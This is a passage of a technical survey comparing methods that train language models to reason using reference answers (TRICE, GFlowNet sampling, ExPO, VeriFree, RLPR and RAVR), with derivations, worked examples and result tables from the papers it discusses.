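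In the counting problem, a stored trace lasts 26 proposals on average. Suppose the hinted model always ends on 36 and half its traces are bare assertions. After 26 proposals, 37% of the hinted traces would still be in memory, and the share of bare assertions would have fallen from 50% to about 20%. It would keep falling toward 3% if the model stayed fixed. In real training the posterior changes too, so Phan and colleagues expect little bias only when traces are replaced quickly relative to changes in the model.

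### What the control variate does

So far TRICE learns nothing from a wrong proposal. To use it, Phan and colleagues add a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts from a noisy estimate to reduce the noise. Averaged over the model's own traces, ∇ log π(z̃|x) is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting β times this gradient therefore leaves the average update unchanged. The update for one question becomes

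- (1 − β) ∇ log π(z̃|x) if the proposal is correct;
- ∇ log π(z|x) − β ∇ log π(z̃|x) if it is wrong, where z is the stored trace.

TRICE sets β to the share of correct proposals among the other questions in the batch. As the model improves, the frequent correct proposals get small weights and the rare failures get large ones. The variance of the update shrinks roughly in proportion to the error rate.

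Without the stored trace, these two lines would be an ordinary policy gradient with a baseline of β. TRICE also replays an earlier success whenever the new attempt fails. On average, the policy gradient supplies μ∇ log μ, and the replays, which happen on the remaining 1 − μ of visits, supply (1 − μ)∇ log μ. The sum is the full gradient of log μ, provided the stored trace is a posterior sample.

A shared β works poorly for hard questions. If v₊ is the variance of the gradient over correct traces and v is the variance over all traces, the update's variance is (1 − 2βμ)v₊ + β²v. Suppose a question has μ near zero and the other questions in its batch succeed 80% of the time, so β is 0.8. If v and v₊ are about equal, the control variate raises the variance for that question by 64%. Phan and colleagues also tried a separate running estimate for each question but saw no benefit.

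### The logarithm and hard questions

Phan and colleagues argue that STaR neglects hard questions because of its objective. STaR approximates the gradient of μ, which equals μ∇ log μ, so a question that the model solves once in a thousand attempts gets a thousandth of the weight it would get under TRICE's objective. STaR's actual loop follows this formula only roughly. It adds one trace for each question the model solves with greedy decoding, whatever the question's μ, and none for a question that has no accepted trace with or without a hint.

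*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the objectives by how much each multiplies the gradient of μ. Ordinary reinforcement learning multiplies it by 1, GRPO by 1/√(μ(1 − μ)), and log-likelihood by 1/μ. At μ = 0.001 these weights are 1, about 32, and 1,000. The paper's method approximates the log-likelihood gradient by averaging over only the successful attempts in a group. It matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks when used to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

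But that method stores no past successes, so a group with no success still gives no gradient. With eight attempts per question, its average weight at μ = 0.001 is about 8, far short of 1,000. *SERA* (2026) gives harder questions more attempts to reduce this shortfall. In TRICE, the stored trace lets a hard question keep its full weight between successes.

### Results with PaLM 2

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. Most BBH tasks had 150 training questions and 100 test questions. All the methods used prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors placed before the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Unless the table notes otherwise, the TRICE runs and the BBH runs of STaR and rejection sampling started from worked examples that the model wrote itself.

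| Accuracy of PaLM 2-M, greedy decoding | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on answers alone | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| Tuning on human-written solutions | – | 58.6% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, four attempts per question | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8% | 74.7% |
| TRICE with control variate, from human-written examples | 76.7% | 77.7% |

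TRICE beat STaR by a wide margin on both benchmarks, but a better target distribution may not be the main reason. STaR trains for many steps on one fixed set of traces, and on 19 of the 27 BBH tasks it ended up reproducing that set almost word for word. With 150 questions per task, overfitting alone could explain much of the gap.

The comparison with rejection sampling is more informative about the sampler, since both methods target the same posterior. TRICE scored higher on BBH, but on GSM8K rejection sampling reached 77.9%, slightly above even the TRICE run that started from human-written examples. TRICE reached high training accuracy much faster, but a memory adds little when a few attempts usually include a success.

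Getting closer to the posterior also didn't remove bad reasoning. In one BBH question, loquats are the cheapest fruit and plums cost less than apples. The TRICE model wrote that apples cost less than loquats, which is false, and then correctly chose plums as the second-most expensive. Phan and colleagues found such cases much less often on GSM8K, where a wrong argument rarely produces the right number, but they did not formally measure reasoning quality.

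### When no proposal succeeds

TRICE's proposals come from the prior, so the sampling barrier still applies to them. The GSM8K run had 5,000 steps of 128 questions each, or about 86 proposals for each of the 7,473 training questions. A question that stayed at μ = 0.01 would have a 58% chance of at least one success, and one that stayed at μ = 0.001 would have only an 8% chance. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) cites the inefficiency of sampling from the prior on such questions as a reason to use a trained posterior.

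For a question at μ = 0.001, the result then depends largely on the starting trace. If the guide wrote a correct trace, that trace would probably stay in memory for the whole run, and the model would train on it dozens of times. As in STaR's rationalization, the model would be training on a hinted trace without the correction that a posterior sample would provide. Repeated training might raise μ enough for proposals to succeed, but the new traces would probably resemble the hinted one, including any shortcut in it.

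The experiments barely test this case. On GSM8K, starting from hinted traces slowed training and worsened the results, so Phan and colleagues filled the memory with the model's own unhinted attempts and used the answer only to check traces. TRICE still found a correct trace for 98.8% of the training questions, so few of them can have been too hard for PaLM 2 to solve without hints.

The BBH runs did use hinted starts, but the results on one task, multistep arithmetic, suggest that a hint can help very little. TRICE reached 2% on that task when it started from the model's own worked examples and 59% when it started from three written by people. The human examples changed the prior that every proposal was drawn from, whereas the hint changed only the initial contents of the memory.

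A guide that kept supplying traces throughout training could avoid this dependence on the prior. Phan and colleagues tried this with reweighted wake-sleep, which trains a guide alongside the model and weights each of the guide's traces by π(z|x)s(z)/q(z), the correction that STaR leaves out. This method sometimes led both the guide and the model to write empty traces. The weight is a product of per-token ratios, most of which are below one, so longer traces tend to get smaller weights.

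Careful tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but then the guide learned to copy the unaided model's reasoning and add the correct answer at the end. In one problem about renovating a house, the guide's reasoning arrived at a loss of $10,000, but it then gave the reference answer, a profit of $70,000. The KL divergence between the guide and the unaided model was about 0.61 over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless use separately trained posteriors.

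### Training a sampler with a GFlowNet

Hu and colleagues also train a sampler, but without importance weights. They use amortized inference, in which a model is trained once to sample from the posterior, and each sample then takes no more compute than ordinary text generation.

A GFlowNet learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward. Here the reward for a trace is

R(z) = π(z|x) s(z)

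which is the exact posterior without its normalizing constant μ. A language model can compute R for any given trace, even though it can't easily draw traces in proportion to it. In the counting problem, the sampler should learn to write all four traces in their posterior shares, whereas a method that maximized R would write only lucky guesses.

To get there, imagine the total reward of all traces that begin with a certain prefix as a flow through that prefix. Since a trace may stop at any token, a correctly trained sampler q satisfies

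F(prefix) = R(prefix, then stop) / q(stop | prefix)

For any two prefixes of a trace, the flow through the longer one must equal the flow through the shorter one times the probability that q generates the tokens in between. The training loss sums the squared log-ratio of these two quantities over all pairs of prefixes in the trace. If the loss is zero on all traces, q samples in proportion to R, and training does not require computing μ.

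This loss has two advantages on hard questions. The utility s(z) is the model's probability of the reference answer, so it can distinguish between traces even when none of them would produce that answer in a few attempts. The loss is also valid for traces from any source that could produce every possible trace. Hu and colleagues train on samples from the current sampler, samples drawn at other temperatures, and a buffer of earlier good traces.

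In the reasoning experiments, the sampler takes only the question as input, because it must also work on new questions. The reward depends on the reference answer. Training the sampler is the E-step, and an optional M-step then fine-tunes the answering model on the sampled traces.

### Tests with a few dozen examples

Hu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-J, the model from the original STaR experiments. In one task, the model classified statements about films as objective or subjective after a trace of at most five tokens. For each test question, the sampler generated ten traces, and the final answer was the majority vote over their answers.

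With 10 labelled examples, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for fine-tuning on the labels alone. With 20 examples, GFlowNet training reached 81.1% and fine-tuning 69.1%, but with 50, fine-tuning did better, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%. Adding the M-step to GFlowNet training raised accuracy to 75.2% with 10 examples and 89.9% with 50, but lowered it to 78.7% with 20. Typical traces were "about a factual event" and "about the movie experience", which are closer to labels than to reasoning.

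The other task was adding and subtracting small whole numbers with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time. The training data was 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 demonstrations with full working that seeded the buffer. One baseline was PPO, the older reinforcement-learning algorithm that GRPO is based on.

| Accuracy on sums | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
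|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written working | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 seed traces | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, 10 seed traces | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet, no seed traces | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

Without seeds, the GFlowNet did worse on three-number sums than the untrained model with 20 worked examples in its prompt, which scored 35.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that finding good traces becomes very difficult without a few to start from. Seeds also mattered on the film task, where the model generated them itself when prompted to work backwards to a reason. Without them, the GFlowNet did no better than ordinary fine-tuning with 10 or 20 examples, and much worse with 50. Hu and colleagues expect TRICE to struggle when good traces are hard to find, but acknowledge that their own method doesn't solve this problem either.

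The rewards in the arithmetic task also cast doubt on the idea that the GFlowNet did well because it matched the posterior. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO learned simply to repeat the sum. That trace had a log-reward of −2.39, while the correct working had −11.72, so an exact sampler would write the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the working. The trained GFlowNet wrote the correct working, so it can't have matched its target on this question. Its success more likely came from the seed traces.

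GFlowNet training has since spread to much larger models. *FlowRL* (2025) applied a related loss to long mathematical reasoning, using a small extra network to estimate the normalizing constant. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that replacing this network's output with random noise did not lower accuracy. They instead estimated the constant from each group of attempts, and trained models with up to 235 billion parameters.

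These versions reward the final answer directly and sample every attempt from the question alone. Their target multiplies the probability of correct traces by a fixed factor but, unlike the exact posterior, still includes wrong ones. When every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all equal, so, as in GRPO, the update only pulls the model towards its reference copy.

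## ExPO: self-written explanations as positive examples

TRICE and GFlowNets aim for the exact posterior, and both struggle when the model starts with almost no correct traces. ExPO (Self-Explanation Policy Optimization) instead uses traces that the model writes with the reference answer in its prompt, as in STaR's second attempts. Zhou and colleagues, who presented ExPO at NeurIPS 2025, call these traces self-explanations and use them as positive examples in reinforcement learning when every attempt in a group is wrong. They arrived at the idea independently and noticed the resemblance to STaR later. Their main additions are a theory of which positive examples are useful and a comparison of self-explanations with expert-written solutions.

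(Two unrelated methods from 2026 have almost the same name. *FG-ExPO* (2026) adjusts GRPO's penalty and its choice of questions, while *EXPO* (2026) trains policies built on diffusion and flow-matching models.)

### Two criteria for a useful example

Both of ExPO's criteria compare examples for the same question:

- **In-distribution:** the better example has a higher probability, π(z,y|x), when the model sees only the question.
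- **Positive learning signal:** the better example's trace has a higher utility, s(z) = π(y\*|x,z).

The second criterion can rank two attempts even when both end in wrong answers, which a right-or-wrong reward can't do. The criterion follows from the formula for the model's overall chance of success, μ = Σ π(z|x) s(z). Moving probability from a low-utility trace to a higher-utility one raises μ, whatever answers the two attempts gave.

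On a hard question, an unaided attempt is likely but has low utility, while an expert's solution has high utility but is one the model would rarely write. According to Zhou and colleagues, a self-explanation falls between the two in both probability and utility. They don't specify how to trade one against the other, whereas the exact posterior fixes this tradeoff by multiplying them. In the counting problem, that product is largest for the lucky guess. ExPO's criteria don't rule out such a result, since neither requires valid reasoning.

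Zhou and colleagues tested whether explanations from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model met the criteria. The model assigned a much higher likelihood to its own explanations than to expert solutions, and GPT-4o usually judged that the explanations contained more correct steps than the model's unaided attempts. The paper's Lemma 2, the mean-utility inequality, holds for the exact posterior, so it guarantees nothing about these explanations.

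Length complicates the first criterion. In one example, the problem is to compute 9!/8! without a calculator. The expert solution is a single line of algebra, while the model defines the factorial, notes that 9! = 9 × 8!, and then divides. The model's explanation is closer to its usual style, but the probability of a whole text shrinks with every token. A 15-token solution with an average probability of 0.1 per token has a total probability of 10⁻¹⁵, while a 200-token explanation at 0.8 per token has a total of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so the shorter solution would rank higher if the criterion were applied literally.

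### Why likely examples should help more

The argument for the first criterion starts from a single training step. A step on one example (z̄,ȳ) moves the model's parameters along the gradient of that example's log-probability. If J is the model's expected accuracy, α the learning rate and w the weight that the algorithm gives the example, then to a first approximation

ΔJ ≈ α w · ∇J · ∇ log π(z̄,ȳ|x̄)

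The true gradient ∇J is a sum over all correct attempts, in which each attempt counts in proportion to its probability. If the training example is correct, it appears in that sum too. Separating it from the rest gives

∇J · ∇ log π(z̄,ȳ|x̄) = P(x̄) π(z̄,ȳ|x̄) ‖∇ log π(z̄,ȳ|x̄)‖² + cross terms

The first term is proportional to the example's own probability. Doubling a probability of one in a million adds only one in a million to the model's accuracy. The cross terms measure how much the step also changes the probability of other correct attempts. Zhou and colleagues argue that these terms are negligible, because gradients in billions of dimensions rarely point in similar directions unless the texts are very similar. If so, an example helps only if the model already assigns it a fairly high probability.

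Lemma 1 is meant to support this step. It replaces the language model with a finite list of attempts, each with its own score, and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. It assumes that the gradients of any two scores are orthogonal and that all have the same squared length, C. For two different attempts j and k, the proof then gives

∇ log π_j · ∇ log π_k = C (Σ_l π_l² − π_j − π_k)

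By the lemma, this product decreases as π_j increases exactly when π_j is below one half. The product therefore rises as π_j falls from one half toward zero, and it approaches C(Σ_l π_l² − π_k), which is usually not zero. Zhou and colleagues instead take the lemma to mean that the cross terms fade as an example becomes less likely.

Suppose a model has four possible attempts at a question: two wrong ones with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39, and two correct ones with probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001. Under the lemma's assumptions, a training step on the likelier correct attempt improves accuracy in proportion to 0.0139, nearly all of it from the first term. A step on the rarer one gives 0.0060, three-quarters of it from the cross term. The rarer attempt therefore provides 43% as much benefit, though it is only one-ninth as likely. This is because raising the probability of either correct attempt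 takes probability mainly from the common wrong ones, which leaves more for the other correct attempt. The lemma therefore favors likelier examples, but by less than the argument suggests.

The assumptions can't hold for a real language model. A model with 3 billion parameters can have at most 3 billion mutually orthogonal gradients, but a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 22 billion two-token texts. The gradients are also unlikely to have equal lengths, because the gradient for a long trace adds up contributions from more tokens. If the gradients for different questions were orthogonal, training on one question would not help with another, so ExPO could not improve accuracy on test questions.

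Whole traces are also so improbable that the first term is close to zero, even for the model's usual attempts. Almost all of the learning must therefore come through the cross terms, from texts that share phrases and steps. This suggests a different reason to train on traces in the model's own wording, since they overlap with many others the model might write. The criterion may well be sound, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

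### ExP-DPO: explanation against attempt

The first of ExPO's two algorithms builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. ExP-DPO makes its pairs as follows:

1. The model sees the question and the reference answer, and writes an explanation z₊. This explanation, with the reference answer, becomes the preferred response.
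2. The model sees only the question and writes an ordinary attempt (z₋,y₋), which becomes the rejected response.
3. Training lowers the loss below, which uses the probability of each response given the question alone.

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(z₊,y\*|x)/π_ref(z₊,y\*|x) − log π(z₋,y₋|x)/π_ref(z₋,y₋|x) ] )

Here π_ref is the starting model, β sets the scale, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the offline version, the starting model writes all the pairs before training. In the online version, the current model writes new pairs after each large batch of updates, so that the explanations reflect the model as it changes.

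Zhou and colleagues compared this with DPO that used expert solutions as the preferred responses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, and measured pass@4.

| Pass@4 after DPO | Offline, self-explanations | Offline, expert solutions | Online, self-explanations | Online, expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, MATH | 45.7% | 38.7% | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| LLaMA, GSM8K | 71.2% | 63.7% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
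| Qwen, MATH | 54.3% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 80.1% | 69.6% | 85.4% | 76.3% |

Self-explanations outperformed expert solutions by 7 to 11 points in seven of the eight comparisons. Expert solutions led by 3.4 points in the online LLaMA result on MATH, which contradicts the paper's caption that self-explanations consistently did better.

Switching from offline to online training raised accuracy by an average of 6.6 points with self-explanations and 9.5 points with expert solutions. Zhou and colleagues credit these gains to fresh explanations that stay close to the current model's output. But expert solutions don't change during training, so the gains with them must come from something else, such as fresh rejected attempts.

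The paper also describes a "deceptively low loss" with expert solutions, where the loss quickly approached zero while accuracy barely improved. To see how the formula allows this, suppose the log-probability is −150 for an expert solution and −50 for the rejected attempt. If training raises the first to −120 and leaves the second unchanged, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05 (with β = 0.1), but the model still assigns the rejected attempt a far higher probability. The model may also learn to tell expert solutions from rejected attempts by style alone, without learning any mathematics.

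### ExP-GRPO: a supervised term for silent groups

The second algorithm keeps GRPO and adds one term:

objective = GRPO objective + β log π(z̃,y\*|x)

where z̃ is the self-explanation. The new term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the explanation, with the answer removed from the prompt. When all the attempts in a group fail, this term still tells the model what to write. It applies to every question, including those that the model can already solve.

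Zhou and colleagues set β, the coefficient on the explanation term, to 0.04 after trying values from 0 to 0.5 on MATH. Accuracy fell at 0.5, which they attributed to relying too much on imperfect explanations, and the model learned more slowly at 0.01. The explanation has more influence than the small coefficient suggests, because GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length and by the group size, whereas the explanation term sums the log-probabilities of all the explanation's tokens. With eight attempts of 200 tokens each and an advantage of 1, each token of an attempt has a weight of 1/1,600, while each token of the explanation has a weight of 0.04, or 64 times as much. If an implementation averaged over the tokens of a 200-token explanation, each would have about a third of the weight of an attempt's token.

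The paper is also unclear about when the model writes the explanations. The formula samples them from the current model, but the text refers to the "initially generated" explanation. If the explanations stay fixed, they should gradually become less typical of the model's writing, the problem that led Zhou and colleagues to prefer online DPO.

### No check on the explanation

As described in the paper, neither algorithm filters explanations for correctness. Checking the final answer would help little, because training attaches the reference answer to every explanation, even when the explanation is wrong. The paper also doesn't mention ExP-DPO checking that the rejected attempt is wrong, so on an easy question it may push the model away from a correct solution.

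In the paper's main example, a box holds six cards: three are black on both sides, two are red on both sides, and one has a side of each color. Someone draws a card at random and sees a red side. The task is to find the probability that the other side is also red. The answer is 4/5, because four of the five red sides belong to the all-red cards. Without seeing the answer, the model counts the five red sides correctly but then assigns all five to the all-red cards, which gives a probability of 1. When shown the answer, it gets this decisive step right.

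The same explanation also states that the box has 6 sides, when six cards have 12, and concludes that the chance of seeing red is 5/6. It later says that the red side could come from four cards with two red sides each, although there are only two such cards. Neither error affects the final answer. In its shortened version of the example, the paper marks every step as correct. Training on this text would teach the model a better way to handle the question, but also two false statements.

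ExPO's second criterion could serve as a stricter check. One would remove the answer from the prompt, add the explanation, and measure the probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues use this probability to justify the method but don't describe using it to select explanations. The check would catch explanations that don't lead to the answer, but probably not the error about the six sides.

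In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), imitating a partly wrong reference worked poorly. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference was always wrong on three of the eight types of decision. GRPO alone solved none of the hard test problems. Adding supervised learning on the reference raised accuracy to only 12.8%, while a method that rewarded guided attempts for reaching the right answer got 99.5%. If the types are equally common and independent, about 15% of hard problems avoid all three faulty ones, so 12.8% is close to the most that pure imitation could achieve. Self-explanations may not contain such systematic errors, but ExP-GRPO's supervised term would reinforce any that they did.

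### When the model can't explain the answer

Zhou and colleagues think a problem is probably too hard for methods like ExPO if the model can't write better reasoning even with the answer in its prompt. In their view, supervised fine-tuning can make a model memorize new knowledge, but reinforcement learning only makes good responses more likely relative to bad ones and keeps the model close to its starting point.

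That reasoning fits ExP-DPO better than ExP-GRPO, whose extra term is supervised fine-tuning. For ExP-GRPO, the more direct problem is that the model has no good explanation to imitate. GPT-J also lacked good explanations for nearly all the GSM8K problems it had missed, but STaR discarded the failed traces. Without a filter, ExP-GRPO would train on a failed explanation with the right answer attached.

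ExPO therefore requires only that the model can explain the solution once it knows the answer, which is a weaker requirement than sometimes solving the problem without it. How much weaker depends on how much the answer reveals. The two criteria also allow more help than the answer alone, and Zhou and colleagues suggest generating the positive example from part of an expert's solution.

### Results on MATH

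The main ExP-GRPO experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the whole MATH training set. One baseline was GRPO alone, and another added the supervised term to GRPO but used expert solutions instead of self-explanations. MATH problems range in difficulty from level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest).

| Level of MATH test questions | ExP-GRPO, pass@4 | GRPO with expert solutions, pass@4 | GRPO alone, pass@4 | Untrained model, pass@64 | Untrained model, pass@128 |
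|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 96% | 95% | 91% | 97% | 97% |
| Level 2 | 91% | 89% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 86% | 83% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Level 4 | 76% | 65% | 39% | 32% | 42% |
| Level 5 | 23% | 12% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

GRPO's pass@4 is close to the untrained model's pass@64 at every level, as expected if training mostly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. ExP-GRPO did more than that on the harder questions. At level 5, it solved about 305 of the 1,324 test questions within four attempts, while the untrained model solved about 119 within 128 attempts. The test questions were new to the model, so it can't have memorized explanations for them.

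Much of the improvement came from having any worked solution to imitate. At level 5, expert solutions raised GRPO's pass@4 by 10 points, and self-explanations added another 11. At level 4, the gains were 26 and 11 points. The three methods ranked in the same order when Qwen and LLaMA were trained on level-5 questions alone.

The untrained model's pass@128 averages only about 56% over all the test questions, which looks low for this model. If the answer format or a length limit lowered this score, part of ExP-GRPO's lead may come from better-formatted or shorter responses, although a model trained with GRPO could have learned to produce these from easier questions too.

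Larger models gained less from ExP-GRPO. It beat GRPO on MATH by 12 to 18 points in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but by only 5.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 7.0 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. One likely reason is that larger models fail completely on fewer MATH questions and so need explanations less often. The two largest models were also fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, so size wasn't the only difference between them and the smaller models. ExP-GRPO also beat GRPO with expert solutions in all six models, by 3.4 to 10.7 points.

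### Self-written or written without the answer?

ExPO's experiments compare explanations written by the model with solutions written by experts, which also differ in style and level of detail. Zhou and colleagues didn't include a third option, in which the supervised term uses correct solutions that the model wrote without seeing the answer. Such solutions are scarce on the hardest questions, but testing them on the rest of MATH would show whether the benefit comes from seeing the answer or only from the model's own wording.

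Later work provides some of this evidence. In *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) also had a model write traces with the answer in view, but kept only correct ones. They placed each trace in the prompt of a second copy of the model, the teacher, and trained the first copy to match the teacher's predictions. They compared several sources of traces, using Qwen3-8B on four science subjects and a tool-use task. After ten hours of training, the model scored 1.7 to 11.6 points higher on each of the five tasks with its own answer-prompted traces than with traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. This supports ExPO's claim that a stronger model doesn't necessarily write better training examples.

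The answer itself mattered less in most of these tasks. When the teacher was instead given correct traces that the model had written unaided, accuracy was between 3.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than with answer-prompted traces. In chemistry, accuracy was 82.9% with answer-prompted traces, 81.4% with unaided traces and 78.4% with DeepSeek's traces, so most of the advantage over DeepSeek's traces seems to come from using the model's own writing.

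Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces written with the answer in the prompt can make it worse at maths. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for the same 935 maths problems with and without the answer in its prompt. They kept only the traces that reached the correct answer and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the copy trained on answer-prompted traces scored 78.9%, compared with 95.1% for the other copy and 95.2% for the model before fine-tuning.

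This was supervised fine-tuning of a model that could already solve nearly all the test problems, a very different case from the one ExPO targets. The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started lower, is easier to reconcile with ExPO's gains. Its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 82.4% when trained on answer-prompted traces, and to 89.7% when trained on unaided ones. A model can therefore improve by training on explanations, but less than it would by training on its own unaided solutions.

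For questions that the model can't solve, there are no unaided solutions to use instead. Lee and colleagues showed the model the answers only to problems it had failed, and training on the resulting traces still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. They used imitation without reinforcement learning, whereas ExP-GRPO also rewards unaided attempts, which may correct some bad habits before they spread. But this can happen only on questions where some attempts succeed. When every attempt fails, the model still learns mainly from the explanation.

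## RAVR: training the answer-informed and unaided reasoner together

Unlike ExPO, RAVR (Reference-Answer-guided Variational Reasoning) checks each explanation. It computes a utility s(z), the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after explanation z, and rewards explanations that raise this probability. The same model learns both to explain answers it has seen and to solve questions without them, and training makes the two kinds of reasoning more similar.

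VeriFree and RLPR, two methods from earlier in 2025, also used the probability of the reference answer as a reward, but the model wrote its attempts from the question alone. Comparing RAVR with them helps separate the effect of a finer-grained reward from the effect of showing the model the answer.

### The probability of the right answer as a reward

A right-or-wrong reward requires a program that can recognise a right answer. Such a program is hard to write for subjects like law or chemistry, where people can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, a method that doesn't need one. The model writes a trace, a program appends the reference answer, and one more pass through the model gives the probability of that answer, which is used as the reward.

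If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree has the same average gradient as a right-or-wrong reward, because s(z) is the reward a trace would earn on average. In the counting problem, ordinary training gives a lucky guess a reward of 1 in a tenth of samples and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree always gives it 0.1. This removes the noise from sampling the answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that it never increases the gradient's variance.

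The gradient for each trace is

s(z) · [∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(y\*|x,z)]

The first term makes useful traces more likely, and the second trains the model to give the reference answer after them. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, give the second term a weight of 1 after every trace. If a trace ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, they still train the model to answer 6, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives the second term almost no weight after such a trace.

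VeriFree undervalues a trace that leads to the right answer in another form, such as 1.6 instead of 8/5. But in a test on maths problems, adding equivalent answers to the training data improved results only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separately trained model judged the answers. With the 4B and 1.7B models, the two approaches scored within half a point of each other, so VeriFree's main benefit is that training no longer needs a judge.

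Long answers are a bigger problem. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected synonym can make it ten times smaller. VeriFree's training set includes only answers of fewer than seven tokens. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.0063 and the mean is 0.54. Raising the first probability to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but barely changes the mean. On TheoremQA, a set of science and maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% when trained with the mean and 33.5% when trained with the product. Before either kind of training, it scored 41.4%.

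The mean is steadier, but it no longer measures the chance of a right answer. In the example, the model would write the reference answer 0.6% of the time and still receive a reward of 0.54, because the last two tokens are easy to predict once the first is in place. RLPR partly corrects for this by subtracting the same answer's score without reasoning and setting negative results to zero. Without this subtraction, the TheoremQA score fell by 2.7 points.

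Yu and colleagues also compared the reward with human judgments of responses to 50 general questions. They measured how often each method ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. A rule-based checker scored 0.61, mostly because it rejected correct answers in unfamiliar wording, and a trained verifier scored 0.69. The probability reward did better than both, even when it came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Training with it brought a smaller gain, with RLPR averaging 53.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for the same model trained with the rule-based checker.

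### Why a finer reward doesn't remove the sampling barrier

Averaging over ordinary attempts, each weighted by s(z), gives μ times the average over the exact posterior. With unlimited samples, VeriFree would therefore reinforce each trace in proportion to its posterior probability, but with eight attempts it can reinforce only the traces the model sampled.

In the counting problem, a group of eight contains a sound trace only 8% of the time. The other groups consist almost entirely of the usual mistake and guesses. If no guess is right, a right-or-wrong reward gives no signal, but utility still ranks a guess above the usual mistake. Suppose a group has six mistakes with a utility of 0.01 and two guesses with a utility of 0.10. GRPO normalises these to advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, so the update teaches the model to guess. Lin and colleagues give this as a general reason to look beyond the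 model's own attempts, because when rewards are relative, a weak attempt gains probability simply because the others are worse.

RLPR also skips questions whose rewards vary little within a group. This makes training more stable, and removing the filter lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.9 points. But the filter discards questions on which every attempt is equally bad, as well as those on which every attempt is good.

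### Explaining answers to missed questions

Before building RAVR, Lin and colleagues tested whether a small model could explain answers that it couldn't find. They chose 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had got wrong in all eight attempts, taken from CrossThink-QA, a dataset that covers science, economics and other subjects. They put the answer in the prompt and asked the model for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged that more than half of the explanations led correctly to the answer and showed no sign of relying on having seen it.

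The model could solve some of these questions. If it solves a question once in ten attempts on average, it still has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. The judge also saw the reference answer, which may have made it more lenient.

The paper's example asks which of ten energy sources has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant produces. Without the answer, the model estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric power and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. When told that the answer was geothermal, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and 60–70% or more for geothermal. Lin and colleagues consider the new estimates more accurate, and GPT-5 accepted the explanation. The answer may have led the model to consider geothermal power more carefully and recall better figures, or the model may have adjusted its figures to fit the answer.

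### One model under two prompts

RAVR uses one set of weights with two prompts. The unaided prompt contains only the question and defines the prior, π(z|x). The answer prompt also contains the reference answer and defines the answer-prompted distribution, q(z). Under the answer prompt, the model first generates private reasoning and then writes a monologue. Only the monologue counts as the trace, and it is treated in training as reasoning the model could have written from the question alone.

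The method starts from the evidence lower bound, which is the average of log s(z) over q minus KL(q ‖ prior). It replaces log s(z) with an improvement score:

R(z) = max(0, log s(z) − average of log s(z′) over unaided traces z′)

The same score then weights each trace's contribution to the KL divergence, written here as k(z):

objective = average over q of [R(z) − R(z) · k(z)]

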